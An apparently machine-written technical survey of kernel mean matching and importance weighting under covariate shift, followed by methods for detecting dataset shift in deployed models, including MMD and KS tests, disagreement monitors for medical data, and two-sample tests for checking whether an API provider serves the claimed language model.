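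The third result is less surprising if the features nearly determine the diagnosis, because weighting the training examples to match the features of the new data then also corrects the proportions of the diagnoses. The result doesn't show that KMM handles label shift in general.

KMM was the most accurate method in 13 of 23 further benchmark runs. The true weights were better in six, and the two tied in four at the printed precision. In the accompanying technical report, Huang and colleagues count 16 wins for KMM in the same results. The gain from KMM varied greatly. On one set of handwritten digits, the error fell from 0.54 without weights to 0.16 with KMM, but on German credit records it fell only from 0.283 to 0.280. On Ailerons, a regression task, KMM reduced the error from 1.50 to 1.2, while the true weights reduced it to 0.7.

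Huang and colleagues report that KMM always improved on the unweighted model, but also that they found no improvement on the smaller data sets. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the second means that the small gains there were within the noise. Huang and colleagues explain the lack of improvement by noting that weighting reduces the effective number of points, which does more harm when the sample is small.

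Their settings, B = 1,000 and ε = (√m − 1)/√m, constrain the weights only loosely. With m = 100 training points, ε is 0.9, so the average weight can be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.9. This matters in regression, where halving every weight has the same effect as doubling λ. Rescaling the weights to an average of 1 before training prevents this unintended change in regularization.

### How far to trust the weights

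The main theoretical limit is the size of the largest true weight, B. Even with perfect weights, the weighted training average and the new average differ because both come from finite samples. Huang and colleagues bound this difference by a constant times √(B²/m + 1/m′). If B doubles, keeping the first term the same requires four times as many training points. The dimension of the data does not appear in the formula, but it can affect B. If each of ten independent inputs has a value that is twice as common in the new data, the combination of all ten values is 1,024 times as common.

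The weights can be useful without equaling the true ratios. The technical report shows that matching the averages closely gives a nearly unbiased error estimate if the model's expected loss is a smooth enough function of x, as measured by the kernel. The remaining random error depends on the effective sample size.

*Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) compares a model trained with KMM's weights to one trained with perfect weights. Its bound on the difference in their error grows with B and with the condition number of K, the ratio of K's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. This ratio is very large when two training points nearly coincide. With a Gaussian kernel of width 1, it is about 4 for two points at distance 1 and about 400 at distance 0.1. The bound may be too pessimistic in such cases, because how weight is divided between two nearly identical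 points hardly affects the model.

Their experiments are more worrying. On four of nine regression data sets, KMM was worse than no weighting at all. Huang and colleagues had reported improvements on the same four:

| Data set | Huang and colleagues: no weights | Huang and colleagues: KMM | Cortes and colleagues: no weights | Cortes and colleagues: KMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.654 | 0.709 |
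| California housing | 2.29 | 1.24 | 0.395 | 0.595 |
| Kin8nm | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.594 | 0.704 |
| Puma8nh | 1.1 | 0.83 | 0.685 | 0.903 |

The two papers used different biased selections, so their columns aren't directly comparable. Cortes and colleagues also used one rule for the kernel width on every data set and forced the weights to average exactly 1. But their selections should have favoured weighting, since for each data set they reported the one selection out of ten where the true weights helped most. A simpler method did better than leaving the points unweighted on all nine data sets. It grouped similar points with a decision tree and weighted each group by its total number of points divided by its number of labelled points. KMM did better than this method on only two data sets.

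Yu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Analysis of Kernel Mean Matching under Covariate Shift*, studied how well KMM estimates the average output in the new data. Their error bound depends heavily on the choice of kernel. If the true relation of y to x belongs to the kernel's feature space, the bound shrinks as one over the square root of the sample sizes, so four times the data halves it. They consider this condition nearly impossible in practice. For a Gaussian kernel and a relation that isn't smooth, the bound can shrink only as an inverse power of the logarithm of the sample size. If that power is 1, halving the bound requires increasing the sample from 1,000 points to a million.

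The kernel is hard to choose well. A very narrow one makes all points dissimilar and gives them nearly equal weights, so it corrects almost nothing. A very wide one matches little more than the means, as in the MMD test. The usual remedy is to check each setting on held-out data, but this requires labels that the new data don't have. KMM also gives no weights to points left out of the optimization. Cortes and colleagues knew of no principled way around these problems.

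Unlike KMM, other direct methods fit the ratio as a function of x, so they can apply it to any point. Gretton (2011) lists three in his lecture slides. One trains a classifier to tell new points from training points. With equal sample sizes, a point that the classifier gives a 0.8 probability of being new gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) minimises the KL divergence between the weighted training data and the new data, and the third method fits the ratio by least squares. Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun (2026) note in *KMM-CP* that a classifier can produce extreme weights where training points are scarce, whereas KMM caps them. *Robust Importance Weighting for Covariate Shift* (2019) reduces the variance by first fitting a regression, then applying KMM's weights only to its residuals.

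### When weighting fails

Reweighting cannot correct for a change in the relation between input and output. If the model's error on old patients has risen from 30 to 50 per cent since training, the true error on the new data is 30 per cent, but the weighted estimate is still 20 per cent.

New data outside the range of the training data are another problem. Suppose the new sample is 40 per cent young, 40 per cent old and 20 per cent children, and the training data contain no children. If the weights must average 1, KMM returns 0.625 and 2.5, exactly as before. A reader can't tell from these weights that a fifth of the new patients are of an unknown kind, but the squared distance remaining between the weighted average and the new one is now 0.06 instead of zero. This distance is worth reporting along with the effective sample size.

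Laghuvarapu and colleagues let the program drop new points that resemble no training points. They use the weights for conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90 per cent. On molecular data, their method reduced the gap between this target and the actual rate by more than half compared with existing approaches. Their theoretical guarantee is much weaker. At 95 per cent confidence, one term of the error bound is about 6.2 divided by the square root of the effective sample size. This term is 0.78 for the example's effective size of 64 and 0.06 for an effective size of 10,000.

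Amodei and colleagues (2016) considered importance weighting in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a way to keep machine-learning systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions. They warned that the variance of the weights is "very large or even infinite" unless the two distributions are close. It can be infinite even for simple distributions, such as when training inputs follow a standard normal distribution and new inputs follow a normal distribution with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.5. Capping the weights keeps the variance finite but introduces bias. Amodei and colleagues were also concerned that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption without outputs from the new data, so a system that relies on it may fail silently. Even a modest number of labelled new cases would therefore be a valuable check.

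### Weighting in neural networks

Weighting matters most when a model, like the straight line in the 2006 regression, can't fit all the data. Gretton, Smola and colleagues (2009) found that KMM helped most, and most consistently, when the fitted model was simpler than the data might suggest. Large neural networks are at the other extreme because they can often fit every training point.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small images, with weights on the two classes ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the networks labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had almost disappeared. The effect also faded when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases.

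Theory for linear models suggests why. Once a network classifies every training point correctly, training can still lower the loss by making the outputs larger. The loss on these points shrinks exponentially with the output, so a weight of 256 has the same effect as lowering the output by log 256, about 5.5. As the outputs grow, this difference becomes negligible, and the decision boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, whatever the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) developed a formal account of the effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

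Byrd and Lipton restored some of the weights' influence with an L2 penalty, which keeps the network's parameters small, and with batch normalization, which rescales its internal signals. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. But the strength of the L2 penalty determines how much the weights count, and there is no obvious way to choose a strength that gives the intended correction.

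KMM also has difficulty with images and text, because a kernel on raw pixels or words is a poor measure of similarity. A network could supply better features, but training it well requires the weights that KMM is supposed to estimate. *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Deep Learning under Distribution Shift* (2020) addresses this circular dependence by alternating between estimating the weights from the network's current hidden layers or losses and updating the network. The version based on losses needs some labelled new data, because computing a loss requires a label. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) classes the original KMM as incompatible with deep learning and the alternating method as compatible but computationally demanding, since it solves a quadratic program for every batch of data.

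The evidence for this fading comes from models that are small by current standards. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a course project, found the same fading on artificial data and the same collection of small images. Byrd and Lipton used class weights rather than weights from KMM. Their explanation depends on the network fitting its training data almost perfectly, so it may not apply to a large language model that sees most of its training text only once or a few times.

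The fading doesn't affect the use of weights to evaluate a trained network. One computes weights for labelled data held out from training and takes the weighted average of the network's losses on those data, as in the example of the young and old patients. Yu and Szepesvári proposed this for ranking several trained classifiers when the new data have no labels. *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) studies the same kind of estimate for inputs that are not independent draws, such as successive measurements from one source.

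## Detecting dataset shift in deployed systems

A monitor for a deployed model repeats a two-sample test as new data arrive. Setting one up takes five steps:

1. Choose a reference sample from data on which the model is known to work.
2. Choose a representation of each data point, such as raw pixels or the output of a neural network.
3. Choose a test.
4. Set the threshold for an alarm.
5. After an alarm, find out whether the shift does any harm.

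If the representation comes from a trained network, the reference should be held-out data from the same period as the training data, not the training data themselves, because networks tend to be more confident about points they were trained on.

The reference can stay fixed or move along with the data. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) used a moving reference in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*. They compared each batch of 50 Android malware samples with the batch before it, and retrained their classifiers only when a detector signalled a change. Classifiers trained once averaged at most 84 per cent accuracy, while retraining on every batch gave 93 to 97 per cent. Retraining after alarms came close to the higher figures with far fewer retrainings, though a detector built on a one-class support vector machine generally did better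 than the MMD. All these accuracies are optimistic, because the classifiers' settings were tuned on the test data. A moving reference can also miss slow drift, because each batch resembles the last, and the model can become badly outdated without an alarm.

Repeated testing also affects the choice of threshold. A daily test at the 5 per cent level gives about 18 false alarms a year even if the data distribution never changes.

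### Choosing a representation

The best-known comparison of representations is *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They simulated ten kinds of shift in two image collections, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. Some shifts added noise to the images, or rotated, moved and enlarged them. Others removed images of one class, or made adversarial changes, small alterations designed to make a classifier err. Most shifts affected 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the images. The tests received between 10 and 10,000 new images, but the kernel tests were limited to 1,000 because of the computation they required.

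The alternative to the MMD was a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test on each coordinate of the representation. A KS test measures the largest gap between two samples' cumulative distributions. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, each of the K tests must have a significance level of 0.05/K. That is 0.005 for the ten outputs of a classifier and about 0.00006 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image.

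The table gives the share of simulated shifts that each combination detected.

| Representation | KS tests, 100 images | MMD, 100 images | KS tests, 1,000 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 28% | 54% | 55% |
| Principal components | 36% | 38% | 54% | 55% |
| Random projection | 27% | 31% | 55% | 54% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 43% | 56% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 38% | 55% | 59% |
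| Classifier outputs | 47% | 35% | 70% | 50% |

The best combination was separate KS tests on the class probabilities from a classifier trained for the task. This requires no extra model when the monitored system is itself a classifier. The MMD, however, had its worst result at 1,000 images with those same probabilities. It did best with an untrained autoencoder, a network with random weights that compresses each image to 32 numbers. A comparison of the two tests therefore means little unless it specifies the representation.

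One likely reason for the difference is that a confident classifier's probabilities are nearly all close to 0 or 1. With the kernel width set by the median heuristic, the MMD mostly compares how often the classifier predicts each class. A KS test depends only on the order of the values, so it can detect a slight but widespread loss of confidence.

The averages also combine shifts with very different detection rates. When the new data contained only zeros or only one class of photograph, and some of the images were also rotated or moved, the KS tests on classifier outputs needed just 20 images to detect the shift every time. They detected the faintest noise only 10 per cent of the time, even with 10,000 images. With only ten images, the MMD with the untrained autoencoder detected strong noise 50 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for the KS tests.

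Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced part of this benchmark. Their detection rate for the MMD at 1,000 images was within 0.007 of the published one. They also reported MNIST and CIFAR-10 separately, and the results show how hard photographs are for a test on raw pixels. With 1,000 images, the MMD detected the removal of a class 60 per cent of the time on MNIST and 27 per cent on CIFAR-10. It detected adversarial changes to CIFAR-10 7 per cent of the time. Each percentage comes from only 15 comparisons, so 7 per cent is a single detection, about what false alarms alone would produce.

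In the original benchmark, KS tests on classifier outputs detected an average of 83 per cent of adversarial shifts across both collections at the same sample size. Adversarial changes are designed to alter the classifier's outputs while hardly changing the pixels.

### Adding the outcome to the test

Pullu and colleagues tested inputs and labels together, because tests on inputs alone miss a change in the relation of output to input. They used 20 artificial data streams from five families, in which the rule that assigns the labels changes while the distribution of the inputs stays the same. The MMD and tests based on random projections detected the change in every family. KS tests run on each column separately missed it in two families. Other tests that examined one column at a time missed it in four, and detected it in the fifth only because of a flaw in the program that generated the streams.

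The result depends on having true labels. A model's own predictions can't replace them, because a fixed model gives the same prediction for the same input, so the joint distribution of inputs and predictions stays the same whenever the distribution of inputs does. Pullu and colleagues did not establish whether the successful tests detected the changed relation between inputs and labels or only a change in the proportions of the labels.

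### False alarms on 137.5 million rows

Their largest experiment used a table of 137.5 million rows that feeds the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. Before testing, they found that 148 of the 158 simple numeric columns held only zeros. The table also had no outcome column, so they made an artificial label. At first, the label was positive when a collection of products resembled a starting item in its images. Under drift, it increasingly depended on resemblance in text instead. The two rules disagree on 57 per cent of rows. Once the drift had fully set in, the strong version changed about 26 per cent of the labels and the weak version about 1.4 per cent.

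Pullu and colleagues divided the table into 50 consecutive buckets and compared each with a fixed reference sample. The standard MMD test raised an alarm for every bucket with drift, but also for 98.4 per cent of those without. They suggest that the false alarms occurred because the kernel width, which they estimated from subsamples of 3,000 rows, varied by a few per cent between buckets. They did not test this explanation, and it is probably incomplete, since a permutation test keeps its false-alarm rate at any width chosen without using the group labels.

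The reference and the buckets may really have differed. Both samples were the first rows available rather than random draws, and two identifier columns had clearly different distributions in the two samples even without drift. Pullu and colleagues blame these columns for the failure of the separate KS tests, which raised an alarm at every bucket. If the columns also affected the MMD, most of its "false" alarms correctly detected a difference in how the rows were selected. A sensible first fix would be to draw both samples at random and leave out the identifiers.

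A faster version of the MMD did much better. It uses random Fourier features, which rely on the fact that a Gaussian kernel is an average of waves:

k(a, b) = E cos(w · (a − b))

where w is a random frequency from a normal distribution whose spread is 1/σ. The procedure is:

1. Draw a few hundred frequencies w.
2. For each row x, compute the cosine and sine of w · x for every frequency.
3. Average these numbers over each sample.
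4. Take the squared distance between the two lists of averages and divide it by the number of frequencies. The result approximates MMD².

The amount of computation now grows in proportion to the number of rows, not its square. Comparing a bucket of 2.75 million rows with 100,000 reference rows would normally require 275 billion similarities between the two samples, plus those within each sample. The fast version computes 200 features per row, or about 570 million numbers in total. It took 2.7 seconds per bucket, while the standard test took 36 seconds on its small subsamples.

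Pullu and colleagues also replaced shuffling with an empirical threshold. They computed the fast statistic for the 29 drift-free buckets of one scenario and set the threshold near the 99th percentile, at 0.003. This allows for ordinary variation between buckets, which a permutation test would flag as a real difference. Under strong drift, the test detected 80.4 per cent of the affected buckets with 3.2 per cent false alarms. The detection rate was 95 per cent when drift was sudden and 71 per cent when it was gradual.

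The false alarms all appear to come from one drift-free bucket, which exceeded the threshold in every scenario. One alarm in 29 drift-free buckets is a false-alarm rate of 3.4 per cent. The rate was slightly lower in the scenario where drift came and went, which had 38 such buckets. The rows in this bucket were unusual, with collections 19 per cent larger than those in the reference and similarity scores 11 to 13 per cent lower. The same bucket largely determined the threshold, because the 99th percentile of 29 values is close to their maximum. More drift-free data would make the threshold more reliable.

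The test did not detect weak drift. The change in the mean embedding is proportional to the share of labels that change, and this share was 18 times smaller than under strong drift. The squared MMD was therefore 18² = 324 times smaller, too small to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### When a significant shift is harmless

With large samples, even trivial differences become statistically significant. Rabanser and colleagues found a shift between MNIST's own training and test sets, which researchers usually treat as samples from the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. They also split a collection of objects photographed from all sides, putting half of the viewing angles in the reference sample and half in the new one. The tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate as before.

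A p-value doesn't measure the size of a shift either. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two pairs of artificial samples, one differing only in a small region and the other differing widely. The MMD test gave a p-value of 0.016 for both pairs, but a classifier trained to tell the samples apart was right 53.1 per cent of the time for the first pair and 64.9 per cent for the second. Doubling the amount by which this accuracy exceeds one half gives a lower bound, here 0.06 and 0.30, on the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any event. Lu and colleagues use the accuracy to sort shifts between road tests of self-driving cars into negligible, moderate and large, and correct only the moderate ones by weighting.

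Another option is to test whether the distance exceeds a tolerance ε instead of zero. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?*, take ε from a pair of data sets whose difference has proved acceptable, such as two on which the same model works well. Shuffling can't provide the threshold for this test because it simulates two identical distributions, whereas the null hypothesis now allows them to differ. Zhou and colleagues use a normal approximation, which puts the threshold at ε + 1.645 · s/√m for the 5 per cent level, where s/√m is the standard error of the estimated distance.

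They also rescale the distance, because two pairs of distributions with the same MMD can be unequally easy to tell apart. For a kernel with a maximum of 1, their measure is

MMD² / (4 − E k(x, x′) − E k(y, y′))

This ratio is larger when each distribution is tightly concentrated, because less noise obscures the difference. Treating {0, 1} and {2, 3} from the earlier example as whole distributions gives 1.162/(4 − 0.803 − 0.803), or about 0.49.

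To check that the test tracks a model's behaviour, the researchers compared ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a later version of it. They sorted its 1,000 classes into ten groups by how much a classifier's confidence differed between the versions, and used one group to set the tolerance. With samples of 150 images, the test rejected at most about 5 per cent of the time for groups where the difference in confidence was no larger than in that group, and more often for the others.

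Zhou and colleagues interpret a failure to reject as "within tolerance". This is too generous, because a test on a small sample can fail to reject even when the shift is large. Evidence that the shift is acceptable would come from reversing the hypotheses and rejecting the null hypothesis that the distance is at least ε.

Even a small distance does not guarantee safety if the change affects exactly the cases that are difficult for the model. Checking the model itself is more direct. Rabanser and colleagues train a classifier to separate reference images from new ones, have someone label the images it classifies as new with the most confidence, and measure the original model's accuracy on those. This requires far fewer labels than labeling all the new images. But the selected images are the most unusual ones, so the model's accuracy on them may be lower than on the new data as a whole.

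### Detecting failure in medical data without labels

In medicine, labels may arrive too late for such a check, or never. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a monitor based on disagreement between plausible versions of one model. The last layer of the network produces a range of possible outputs for each case. The monitor draws many sets of predictions from this range and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the model's usual predictions. It raises an alarm if this rate is unusually high compared with the rates on held-out data from the training period.

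They compared it with other methods on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. One used Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of lymph nodes in which the task is to find metastases. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, so a model trained at some hospitals can fail at another. The table shows how often each method detected the shift from 50 unlabelled cases, at a significance level of 10 per cent.

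| Data | MMD with a learned kernel | Tests on classifier outputs | Detectron | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records | 27% | 46% | 82% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 photographs | 5% | 12% | 83% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 slides | 69% | 87% | 96% | 99% |

Detectron, an older disagreement method, needs the training data and further training during monitoring. The new method needs neither, which helps when privacy rules prevent a hospital from keeping the training data. On the heart disease records, the new method's results had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. With only ten slides from Camelyon17, the MMD detected the shift 42 per cent of the time and the new method 89 per cent.

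A monitor must also avoid false alarms, since one that always raised an alarm would score 100 per cent in this table. To test this, Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and followed it in half-yearly steps. Its performance hardly fell, and their monitor raised few alarms compared with the alternatives. But disagreement depends only on the inputs. If a new treatment saves patients who would previously have died, and the same kinds of patients keep arriving, the predictions become wrong without any increase in disagreement.

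### Comparing the text of language models

Customers who use a language model over the internet cannot see which model produces the answers. A provider might substitute a cheaper version, such as a quantized one, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting such a substitution as a two-sample problem, comparing the provider's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model to the same prompts.

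They use a Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two texts have the same symbol. This kernel is not characteristic. Suppose one model answers "aa" or "bb" with equal probability, and another answers "ab" or "ba" with equal probability. Two answers agree in one position on average, whether they come from the same model or from different ones, so the MMD is zero. With this kernel, the MMD depends only on how often each symbol occurs at each position, not on how symbols combine.

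A kernel that is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise would separate these two models, but it would need enormous samples because long answers are hardly ever identical. Gao and colleagues accept that the Hamming kernel misses such differences because it has more power in small samples. They report that it works well for detecting quantization, watermarking and further training of a model.

A later audit, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), had less encouraging results when it examined providers that mix answers from a substitute model with answers from the real one. When the substitute was a quantized version of a smaller model, the test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, the false-alarm rate. The audit also found large distances between copies of the same model, even from a reputable provider, because the software that runs a model affects its output. An alarm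 may therefore be correct that two sources produce different text without proving that the provider substituted a model. Before accusing a provider, an auditor would have to measure how much trusted copies differ when they run on different software.

### Drift as dependence on time

All the monitors above require choosing where the reference data end and the new data begin. Treating time as a variable avoids this choice. *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains* (2019) defines drift as dependence between the data and their arrival times. Its detector, DAWIDD, tests for this dependence with HSIC on a single window of recent data. According to the survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), DAWIDD makes fewer assumptions about the data and the drift than any other detector compared there.

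HSIC between values and their positions in a series can reveal a temporary change that the MMD between the two halves misses. Suppose eight values arrive in the order 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. Both halves contain the same values, so the MMD between them is zero. With Gaussian kernels of width 1 for both the values and their positions, HSIC is 0.044, compared with an average of 0.026 over all possible orders. Eight points are too few for a firm conclusion, since 8 of the 70 possible orders give an HSIC at least this large (p = 0.11), but a longer series with the same pattern would give a much smaller p-value.

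The test assumes that, without drift, the points are independent draws. Neighbouring measurements are often similar, and many datasets follow daily or weekly cycles. Either can trigger an alarm when there has been no lasting change.

When the true outputs are available, the same idea can reveal a change in how y depends on x. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data* (2017) proposes computing HSIC between time and a model's scaled prediction errors. If the relation between x and y is stable and the model describes it well, the errors should not depend on time, even when the inputs do.
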